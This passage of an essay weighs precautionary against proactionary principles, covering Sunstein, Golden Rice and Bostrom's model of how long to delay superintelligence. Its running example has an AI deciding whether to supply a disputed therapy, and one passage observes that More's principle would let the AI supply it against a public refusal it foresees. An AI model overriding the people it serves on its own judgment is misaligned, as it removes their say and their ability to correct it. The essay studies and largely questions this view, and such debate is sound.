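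Someone can count lost benefits and still give them less weight than harms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a view on which a government's duty not to harm its citizens overrides its weaker duty to benefit them. Premise 3 of the costs of delay objection, that a benefit forgone counts as much as a harm caused, is incompatible with this view. But the objection includes no claim about who must prove what, so an objector need not accept More's burden of proof.

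Equal weight and a burden of proof can even require different decisions. More does not say how much proof he wants, but suppose that whoever bears the burden must be 80 percent sure of their case. Consider two technologies:

- Technology A has a 70 percent chance of killing 100 people and a 30 percent chance of saving 1,000. On average it saves 230 lives, but a regulator who puts the burden on innovators will ban it.
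- Technology B has a 70 percent chance of saving 100 people and a 30 percent chance of killing 1,000. On average it costs 230 lives, but a regulator who puts the burden on opponents will allow it.

A regulator who weighed lost benefits and harms equally would allow A and ban B. More could reply that opponents need only show that a restriction does more good than harm on average. The burden of proof would then matter only when nobody could estimate this.

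More's own argument about the burden of proof relies more on liberty than on consequences. He points out that the common law makes people liable for injuries they cause, in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen. He thinks a precautionary ban is like an injunction that no court has granted. This may persuade people who value the freedom to innovate for its own sake, but it gives little help to an objector who argues from the number of deaths.

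The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there is. Companies that must show a product is safe have a reason to study it, while companies that can sell it until somebody proves harm may prefer not to know. Kelsey could keep asking Merrell for better evidence about thalidomide because the law put the burden on the company. In the therapy case, the AI knows far more about the therapy than the citizens who object to it, so More's rule would put the burden on the people least able to meet it. A compromise in the literature would share the burden by requiring opponents to produce some evidence of serious harm and proponents to supply information about the product.

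### Weak and strong precaution

Weak versions of the precautionary principle hold that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The usual example is the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require much more. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. It omits Rio's requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, the reverse of More's rule.

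In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the principle as sensible but almost truisms. He attacks a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He argues that this rule forbids every course of action, including inaction. Regulation also creates risks by depriving people of benefits or driving them to dangerous substitutes, so the rule forbids the very regulation it requires.

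The drug lag is his most familiar example. Another is arsenic in American drinking water. Lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would cost more than $200 million a year and might save from 5 to 112 lives. But the cost might lead some people to leave their local water system and dig private wells, which can contain far more arsenic. Both limits therefore carry risks, so a regulator who wants to avoid every possible risk cannot choose either one.

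Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, and they tend to think of nature as benign. They therefore notice the danger of a new drug more readily than that of the disease. Critics of the FDA explain its caution in a similar way, though Sunstein applies the explanation to the public as well as to officials.

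Sunstein's argument supports More's demand that regulators count lost benefits, but not where More places the burden of proof. Sunstein only asks regulators to consider all the risks and proposes no rival principle. Regulators could do as he asks and still restrict a technology whenever the risks of allowing it are greater than the risks of restricting it.

### Replies to Sunstein

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a dilemma posed by critics, who argue that weak versions of the principle are vacuous and strong ones irrational. Defenders mostly answer that the strong version Sunstein criticizes is a straw man. Few people think that any risk, however small, should trigger precautions, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. With asbestos, for instance, governments waited for proof and many people died. This answer is good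 where the risks are clearly unequal, but weaker for drugs, since people may die whichever way the regulator errs.

Other defenders limit the precautionary principle to ruinous or irreversible harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases his version on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious for general use, because it would choose an option worth either 7 or 6 over one worth either 15 or 5. Gardiner therefore applies it only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the threat is realistic, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.

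These conditions might fit a technology that could destroy civilisation, but they do not fit the therapy case. Patients with a fatal disease care a great deal about what they could gain, and for them the worst outcome of waiting is also death.

Some defenders treat precaution more generally as a way to decide when the probabilities needed for cost-benefit analysis are unknown. Even then, a rule can count lost benefits. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, imagines a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death is valued at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, the outcomes under each scientific opinion, if it is right, are as follows.

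| | Only iron acetate will save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron acetate** | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17. Regret is the difference between an outcome and the best outcome available if the same opinion is right. Minimising the greatest regret favours adding the chemical, because doing nothing may miss the chance to save the lake. Hansson thinks maximin better captures precaution, while others prefer the regret rule because it accounts for forgone benefits. So a cautious person without probabilities can still consider the benefits lost through delay.

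Steel's own version answers Sunstein more directly by requiring that a precaution not be ruled out by the same standard that justifies it. If a ban would threaten as much harm as the product, on equally good evidence, the principle does not recommend the ban. Philosophers still disagree about whether precaution can be a coherent decision rule. Rush Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes Martin Peterson's mathematical argument that precaution conflicts with other norms of rational choice, and notes that only some philosophers find the argument convincing.

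A precautionary rule for acting when effects are unknown does little to justify waiting in the therapy case, because the AI already knows what the therapy will do. The remaining uncertainty is about whether supplying it would be wrong.

### Science and public judgment

In his first version of the principle, More tells decision-makers to assess risks by "available science, not popular perception". The 2005 versions warn against "collective emotional reactions" instead of popular perception. In a published talk, More (2006) said that people's fears should not regulate decisions. He also called for a great deal of public discussion, but mainly to stop politicians from giving in to special interests.

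This is mostly good advice on questions of fact, such as whether the therapy causes cancer. But some citizens may oppose the therapy because they think it is wrong to use human embryos. Officials would use More's rule to measure risk, and this objection is not about risk, so calling it emotional does not answer it.

More's principle itself relies on moral judgments that he did not get from science. It ranks risks to human life above risks to other species, and human health above threats limited to the environment. Many people would accept this ranking, but someone who rejected it would not have made a scientific mistake.

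More partly recognises the difficulty in his November 2005 draft. He adds a rule that decision-makers should respect the diversity of people's values and, whenever feasible, let people make their own trade-offs. This is attractive for many therapies, since patients who want the treatment can have it and those who find it repugnant can refuse. But it will not satisfy citizens who object to what a therapy does to embryos, because their refusal doesn't protect any embryos. They want a decision that binds everybody, so letting each patient choose would decide the question against them.

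The July 2005 version calls for a process open to input from everyone affected, which lets people be heard but leaves the decision to someone else. The Wingspread Statement goes further and calls for a democratic process. A reviewer in the Jesuit magazine *America* thought that Sunstein's response to supposed public irrationality undercut people's rights to knowledge and consent. The same complaint applies to More, at least when he treats a moral objection as a mistake about risk.

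More's principle also gives the AI no clear reason to predict the public's verdict. If popular feeling should not decide the matter, neither should an accurate forecast of it, so the AI could supply the therapy even if it expected the public to refuse. The costs of delay objection is more modest because it requires the AI to follow the predicted verdict, whether the public would accept or refuse the therapy. An objector can therefore use More's argument about lost opportunities but must reject his view of public judgment.

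### Accepting casualties

More's principle allows a technology with mixed effects to go ahead, with compensation and repair for the damage. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who reduced More's ten rules to five in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, gives a practical reason for this. He thinks laboratory tests miss effects that appear only once millions of people use a technology, such as the traffic jams and long commutes that cars produced. So he wants society to test technologies by using them, keep testing them, and compensate people quickly when something goes wrong.

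Practolol and Vioxx support Kelly's point about tests, but they also show what learning by use costs the patients.

Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipińska's *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) developed More's idea into a political programme. Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, summarised it in the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*. He compares the precautionary principle to a doctor's oath to do no harm, and the proactionary principle to the saying "no pain, no gain". He says some people will inevitably suffer from experiments, so society should work out adequate compensation for them. He would make the proactionary principle the general rule and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted precaution in a particular case. He and Lipińska also consider giving citizens a right, or even a duty, to take part in science.

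A duty to take part in experiments conflicts with the usual rule that researchers need their subjects' consent. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* explains that research ethics forbids sacrificing participants even when this would bring many other people a treatment sooner. A right to take part is less troubling, but its value depends on how much people know and whether they can refuse. In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith welcome the proactionary programme's concern for fairness but object that it disregards how unequally people are informed about science. Mollen, reviewing a book on experiments in poor countries, quotes its example of refugees who must hand over digital identification to get food and so have no real choice.

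Fuller's example of Facebook shows how easily a forecast can replace consent. The company had manipulated the emotions of 700,000 users through their news feeds. Fuller thought the problem was mainly rhetorical, and guessed that most users would welcome such research if Facebook told them about it and shared the results. Facebook could have checked this prediction by asking them.

Compensation is not an adequate substitute for consent. Money cannot compensate the dead, though it can help their families, and those responsible can pay only the victims they can identify. Graham's estimate of the harm from Vioxx could not identify which of the patients who fell ill would have stayed healthy without the drug. The victims of a hasty decision can be as hard to identify as the victims of delay. Fuller could fairly reply that regulators do not compensate people who die waiting for a drug.

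### Golden Rice

Golden Rice shows how the two principles differ in practice. Scientists genetically modified the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months. PhilRice (2024), the public institute that helped develop the rice, records that the Philippine government approved commercial growing in July 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the permit after a challenge by Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others.

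The court applied the precautionary principle. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* quotes its reasoning that there was no "full scientific certainty" about the rice's effects, good or bad. That phrase appears in the Rio Declaration, but the ruling is closer to the Wingspread Statement, because the court banned commercial growing until government agencies submitted proof of safety. Rio says that uncertainty does not excuse inaction, but it does not say that uncertainty is enough to justify a ban. A regulator following Rio would also have asked whether a cheaper measure, such as monitoring the crop or limiting where farmers could grow it, would give enough protection.

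Under More's principle, the permit would almost certainly have stayed in place, because vitamin A deficiency is a known danger and the harms that opponents feared were uncertain. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had assessed the rice favourably, and opponents would have had to prove them wrong. Both principles would support a ban if there were strong evidence that the rice was poisonous. They disagree when the evidence is incomplete, and the result then depends largely on who has the burden of proof.

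Sunstein had used Golden Rice as an example two decades earlier, because banning it may also cost lives. But the worldwide figure for blindness does not show how many Philippine children the court's decision harmed. That depends on how many of them lack vitamin A, how many would have eaten the rice, and whether they could get the vitamin from capsules or other foods. Both More's rule about substitutes and cost-benefit analysis require this calculation. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that the rice could greatly benefit poor communities.

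Some of the opposition has little to do with safety. In June 2026 MASIPAG opposed another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, which the Philippines had approved for growing. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that the network raised health and environmental risks, but also argued that corporate-owned crops would replace traditional seeds and could trap small farmers in debt. It said that malnutrition resulted from poverty and that new crops were the wrong remedy. Researchers could study the effect on debt, but no safety test can determine how much control farmers should have over their seeds.

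## Estimates of what delaying advanced AI would cost

Max More asked anyone who wants to restrict a technology to estimate what people would lose by it. Bostrom has made two such estimates for the most powerful technologies he can imagine. In 2003 he put the loss at more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay, which led him to put safety far ahead of speed. His 2026 paper cites a much smaller figure, 170,000 deaths a day, or about two a second, which seems to be a reason for speed.

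### Lives that never begin

Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many lives are forgone if humanity delays settling other stars. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If they lived for about a century, each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives. If minds could also run on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

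Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should care more about reducing *existential risk*, the risk of wiping out humanity or permanently ruining its prospects, than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the time available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so by this reasoning it is worth waiting more than 10 million years to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point.

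The essay estimates that delay causes an enormous loss, yet it argues for almost unlimited patience as long as waiting reduces the risk. By its estimate, a delay that left the risk unchanged would simply lose 10¹³ lives a second.

The conclusion also depends on whose interests count. A *person-affecting view* counts only effects on people who exist now, so it gives no weight to lives that never begin. But people alive today will miss anything that arrives after they die, so they have a reason to want speed. The 2003 essay noted this but left open how to balance speed against safety, which the 2026 paper tries to calculate.

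### Two earlier models

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence with the continuing risk humanity faces from other causes until it has one. If those other causes have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilisation each year, it is worth waiting until another year of safety work would add less than about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a safe launch.

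Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk, since they face death from ordinary causes anyway. Giving them better safety techniques might therefore lead them to launch advanced AI sooner without making humanity any safer.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones examines how long people should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance of causing extinction each year it runs. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If the AI also reduces deaths, they should accept a much larger total risk.

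### The choice between now and never

Bostrom's 2026 model concentrates on those deaths. Its simplest version has only two options, launching superintelligence at once or never. Without it, people alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when

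(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97 percent.

The answer depends mainly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Bostrom later said he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that people could live longer on average even if the risk were high.

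### How long to wait

A heart patient may postpone an operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon. Bostrom's next version allows for this by letting people choose when to launch. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. Safety research gradually reduces the danger, so a launch after *t* years kills everyone with probability *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which it falls. Expected remaining life is

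*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the life people can expect to enjoy while they wait. The second is the 1,400 years that follow a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and the chance that it succeeds. The best delay is

*T* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative.

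Suppose research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, so *r* ≈ 0.105. If the risk today is 5 percent, people should launch at once. At 20 percent they should wait about 0.7 years, and at 50 percent about 9.4 years. In the last case, waiting raises expected life from 700 years to about 910, although about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch.

The formula amounts to a rule about each further year. When the current risk is *p*, waiting a little longer is worthwhile if

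*rp* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

The left side is how much the risk falls in a year. The right side is the chance that a person dies during the year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small allowance for the ordinary year of life people enjoy while they wait. Waiting is worthwhile at a risk of 20 percent, where the left side is 2.1 percentage points and the right side is 1.9, but not at 5 percent, where they are 0.5 and 2.3. To justify another year of delay, a developer therefore has to expect it to reduce the risk by roughly two percentage points.

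At this pace of research, the best time to launch is when the risk that the AI kills everyone has fallen to 18.6 percent, however high that risk started. The table gives the best delay for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
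| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These are Bostrom's figures, except that his table has 14.3 years, apparently by mistake, where the formula gives 31.4. The longest delays occur when the risk is high and research is slow but not useless. People need not wait long if research is very fast, and they usually gain little by waiting if it achieves almost nothing.

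Bostrom's calculation makes waiting look worse than it is because one input, the yearly death rate *m*₀, is too high. He sets it at 2.5 percent, though he advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers. The 170,000 daily deaths add up to 62 million a year, about 0.76 percent of the world's population. His figure assumes that everyone has the same yearly risk of dying, but most people now alive are unlikely to die soon. With 0.76 percent in the formula, the best delay from a 20 percent risk rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That is a little too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but a decade is much closer to the truth than 8 months.

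### Discounting, risk aversion and better lives

People often value a benefit less the further off it is. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year greatly reduces the value of the centuries after a launch, but not the importance of the danger of dying soon. If the risk starts at 20 percent and research reduces it by 10 percent a year, this discounting lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years.

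Bostrom finds that the effect of discounting can reverse if life after the launch is better as well as longer. If it is twice as good and the risk today is 50 percent, the best delay is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, 6.7 years at 3 percent and 5.7 years at 5 percent, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life. At the 3 percent rate, however, people should not launch immediately if the risk is above 34 percent, even if life afterwards were infinitely good, because they would have a better chance of reaching it by waiting for the risk to fall.

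Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. To allow for this, Bostrom gives a total of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years the value

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

where *γ* measures aversion to risk. He uses 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people value length of life, which makes a doubling of *x* worth only 1.67 times as much. With life twice as good and a 3 percent discount rate, the best delay from a 50 percent risk rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. From a 20 percent risk it rises from nothing to about a year. People with this attitude would still launch at a risk of about 20 percent, which may suggest that the attitude is not cautious enough to describe most people.

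### A pause after the system is ready

The estimates so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn faster once they have the finished system to examine, though he offers arguments for this rather than data. He therefore treats the years before the system is finished separately from any pause between finishing it and deploying it.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system is ready, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, then by 25 percent over the following year, and by 5 percent a year or less after that. If the risk today is 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends, and brings the risk down to about 20 percent.

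If people could also choose how fast to build the system, the best plan in this scenario would be to have it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch at a risk of about 26 percent. This would add six percentage points of risk but avoid five years of waiting. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It relies heavily on the burst of progress after the system is ready, and on people being willing to pause when the temptation to deploy may be greatest.

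They might also not know how large the risk is. Bostrom adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, so that people can launch after good results and keep working after bad ones. In the same scenario, but with the initial risk unknown, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. As in Carpenter's model of drug approval, waiting has option value when it yields information that could change the decision.

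### Who gains from speed

The best date to launch advanced AI differs from person to person. Bostrom points out that old and sick people are more likely to die during a delay, and that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch. Healthy young people risk less by waiting for a safer one. If a society gives extra weight to the interests of those who are worst off, as many theories of justice require, the best delay is shorter.

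Some views about old age instead favor waiting. If a person who reaches seventy has had a full life and gains little from more of it, the young have the stronger claim to protection, because they could lose a normal lifespan in a failed launch. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because people now spend them in poor health. Even so, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 and over in a study he cites would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

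The model gives a single best date only after someone decides how to weigh the interests of the old against those of the young, so finding the right death rate cannot settle these disagreements. Defenders of public deliberation want the public to make that kind of decision.

### A delay that makes nothing safer

All these versions treat waiting as a way to make AI safer. A wait for public approval may have a different purpose, so suppose that it leaves the risk unchanged. With *r* = 0, expected life becomes

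*E*(*t*) = 40 + e^(−*t*/40)[1,400(1 − *p*₀) − 40].

The exponential shrinks as *t* grows, so waiting longer reduces expected life if the expression in square brackets is positive. It is positive whenever *p*₀ is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. It is best to launch immediately if *p*₀ is below that limit and never to launch if it is above.

Suppose the risk is 5 percent and a public debate takes three years without changing it. Expected life falls from 1,330 years to about 1,237, an average loss of 93 years per person. Discounting at 3 percent a year lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent, but the choice is still between launching now and never launching. The rows for no safety progress in Bostrom's tables follow the same pattern.

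A delay whose only benefit is legitimacy has no value in this model, because the model includes only years of life and their quality. The result follows from that assumption, so it isn't evidence about the value of legitimacy. Anyone who thinks a public decision matters for its own sake would have to add a term for it, and the size of that term can't be derived from the model.

Deliberation could still be justified under the model in two ways. It might lower the risk, for instance if critics noticed a danger that the developers had missed. It might also take place while the developers were waiting anyway. If the best delay for safety is 8 months, a debate that finishes within that time causes no additional deaths.

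The loss of 93 years is also an estimate for delaying the launch of superintelligence as a whole. When an AI already at work holds back one repugnant therapy, most of the fall in death rates may already have happened. Suppose its other treatments have reduced the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,000, and the therapy would reduce it to 1 in 1,400. Waiting three years for the therapy would shorten the average person's expected life by about 1.2 years. People with the disease would lose far more, but the total loss is much smaller than a reader of Bostrom's paper might expect.

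### How soon the cures would come

Bostrom expects superintelligence to devise cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing. In his model, everyone gets the full benefit on the day of a successful launch. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients worldwide.

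These obstacles probably wouldn't disappear as soon as a superintelligence is launched. COVID-19 vaccines spent most of 2020 in trials, and drugs for high blood pressure took more than a decade to become widely used. A superintelligence might predict trial results well enough to make many trials unnecessary, but regulators and patients would first have to trust its predictions.

If cures arrived slowly after a launch, the launch would be less valuable, but its best date would barely change. If death rates stayed at their old level for ten years after the launch, the life expectancy of people who survived a successful launch would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,100. But with a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay would rise only from 8 months to 9. It changes so little because postponing the launch by a year would still postpone the cures by a year.

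The amount of life gained makes a larger difference. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the best delay in the same case would be nearly 11 years. The share of people who get the treatments also matters. Some readers doubted that everyone would get them, and if only one person in ten did, the best delay would be almost three years. The objection that AI will cure less or treat fewer people than its enthusiasts expect is therefore a stronger reply to Bostrom than the objection that it will cure diseases more slowly.

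Medicine might also lengthen life without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that it would soon slow ageing by 90 percent, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch of superintelligence and still be less likely to die in the meantime than if they waited ten years today. Readers complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although he estimates many other quantities. He replied that research on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. This would be another reason to begin any pause as late as possible. It would also mean that existing AI systems could provide much of the benefit that people fear losing through delay.

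### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström notes a "single-minded focus on people alive today" that he finds very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. On the online forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, one commenter argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, which might have wiped out humanity long ago.

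Bostrom replied that he was not claiming the person-affecting view was correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out the implications of each part separately. He added that governments act more as if they served existing citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive lives out their life happily.

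The commenter is right about that difference, and it changes the dates considerably. One reader of the paper proposed a test in which people would give up a tenth of their own expected life for the sake of later generations. If the risk today is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. Most parents would probably think it reasonable to give up that much to lower the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6.

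Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of everyone dying could also be read as the fraction of people a launch would kill. A reader pointed out that the simplest version of his model would then favour killing 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that this version shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress.

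The second part of his answer is a problem for the costs of delay objection. Premise 3 gives a forgone benefit the same weight as a harm, but if killing is worse than letting die, the deaths that a hasty launch causes should count for more than the deaths it prevents. Those responsible for the launch could reply that they did not intend any deaths, but the same is true of a company that sells a dangerous drug.

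Readers also objected that death is not the worst possible outcome. A superintelligence, or a few people who controlled it, might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failed launch were just bad enough to cancel out the value of 1,400 years of good life, the 97 percent limit would fall to about 49 percent. If only one failure in ten were that bad, the limit would be 88 percent. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, and he treats this as a reason to tolerate more risk. That is reasonable only if the survivors would have lives worth living.

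### Speed for the sake of future people

Taking future people into account does not always favour delay. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress can make humanity safer in the long run, even if it increases the danger in the short run.

They argue that progress shortens the time humanity spends at each level of technology. If one level carries a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6 percent over ten years but 4.9 percent over five. They also argue that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. With good policy, risk may therefore rise at first and later fall as a society grows richer, so faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

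The result applies to accelerating technology in general, whereas rushing to build superintelligence accelerates one particular technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases in which acceleration itself adds to the danger. Bostrom's model describes a case of the second kind, because an earlier launch leaves less time for safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument supports economic growth better than it supports an early launch, but it still gives people who care about the distant future a reason to doubt that slower is always safer.

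### From a best date to a decision

On LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out a gap in the surgery comparison. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but in Bostrom's analysis a planner who adds up life-years chooses the date. Kulveit also expected people to cite the paper as a vague argument for acceleration, even though it states that it supports no particular policy.

Bostrom conceded that people might misuse the paper in this way. On the first point, he agreed that the patient should presumably make the final decision, and said that an analysis of the risks could help inform the decision whoever ought to make it. He also thought that, in practice, the decision would probably come from processes that were neither morally ideal nor as legitimate as they could be. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but an objector who wants to act without public approval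 needs a further argument.

Bostrom himself gives practical reasons not to turn the best delay into a policy. A government might impose a pause too early, making people less willing to accept one when it was needed. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden afterwards, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He lists many such dangers without estimating how likely they are, so his list shows that a pause could backfire but not that it probably would.

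He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses his model recommends.

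## How to count the cost of a delay

Bostrom's formula for AI as a whole weighs deaths during a delay against a falling risk of catastrophe. For one disputed therapy, the obvious and simpler calculation is to multiply the lives it would save each year by the years the debate takes. Kazman did much the same for misoprostol and streptokinase. This gross count usually overstates the cost of delay, because some of those people would have died even without the debate and because waiting sometimes prevents deaths.

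### Four corrections

Even without deliberation, patients would have to wait for testing and manufacture. Suppose these take *P* years and deliberation takes *T* years. If both start on the same day, patients wait for whichever finishes last, so deliberation adds *T* − *P* years, or nothing if *P* is longer. With the COVID-19 vaccines, supply limited how many people could be vaccinated. According to Mulligan, manufacturers had produced and distributed at least 14 million doses in the United States by the end of December 2020, enough to give about 4 percent of the population a first dose.

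This deduction applies only if somebody pays for tests and factories while the public may still refuse the product. The American government took that risk in 2020 through a $20 billion programme that included advance orders. If nobody takes it, testing starts only after the verdict, and deliberation adds the full *T* years.

The loss should next be multiplied by *a*, the chance that the public would accept. If the public would refuse, a faster debate would not help patients, and the objector's AI is supposed to respect a refusal it foresees. Critics of the FDA can easily overlook this factor because they usually choose drugs that the agency eventually approved, for which *a* is 1 in hindsight. At the start of human trials, *a* is much lower. In the 1970s it was less than one in ten, so anyone estimating the loss from a year's delay at that stage should have counted less than a tenth of the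 hoped-for benefit.

Uptake matters too, since few treatments reach everyone who could use them. Mulligan notes that vaccination against COVID-19 was slow and far from universal, partly because some people wanted to see how others fared first. But a delay postpones the whole course of adoption, as Kazman argued, so the right multiplier, *u*, is the *eventual* uptake. If uptake would rise by five percentage points a year for ten years and then stay at 50 percent, a one-year delay lowers it by about five points in each of those ten years, which adds up to the full 50. The exception is a treatment that something better will soon replace. If that happened after five years, the loss from the delay would be only about half as large.

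Finally, people may discover a harm during the wait. If the therapy has a chance *f* of containing a flaw that would kill *K* people, and the extra waiting has a chance *d* of exposing it in time, waiting saves *fdK* lives on average. Practolol's side effects emerged only through wide use in Britain, which suggests that *d* may be small. If an AI withholds a therapy worldwide, there is no use abroad to reveal the flaw.

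With *L* for the lives the therapy would save each year if every patient took it, the net loss is

*L*(*T* − *P*)*au* − *fdK*.

### An invented case

Suppose a therapy would save 100,000 lives a year. Deliberation takes three years, and testing takes two years over the same period. There is a 90 percent chance that the public will accept the therapy, and half the patients would eventually take it. There is also a 5 percent chance that it has a flaw that would kill 500,000 people, and a 50 percent chance that the wait would expose such a flaw. All these numbers are invented.

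| Correction | Calculation | Lives lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None (gross count) | 3 × 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Two years of testing in parallel | 1 × 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 90% chance of acceptance | 100,000 × 0.9 | 90,000 |
| 50% uptake | 90,000 × 0.5 | 45,000 |
| Flaw that the wait may expose | 45,000 − (0.05 × 0.5 × 500,000) | 32,500 |

The net loss is about a ninth of the gross count, but it still exceeds the 22,000 deaths that Kazman attributed to the whole review of streptokinase. Correcting the count weakens the costs of delay objection in this case but does not come close to refuting it.

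The even chance of exposing the flaw must apply only to the third year. Testing would happen with or without a debate, so what the tests find does not count as a benefit of deliberation. If nobody learned anything in the third year, the loss would be 45,000.

An objector may also reject the deduction for testing. If the AI already knows that the therapy is safe and effective, as the purest version of the objection assumes, then there is nothing to test and no hidden flaw. The corrections for acceptance and uptake would remain, so with manufacture ready to begin, the loss is 300,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 135,000 lives. But this figure holds only if patients and regulators trust the AI's knowledge enough to do without trials.

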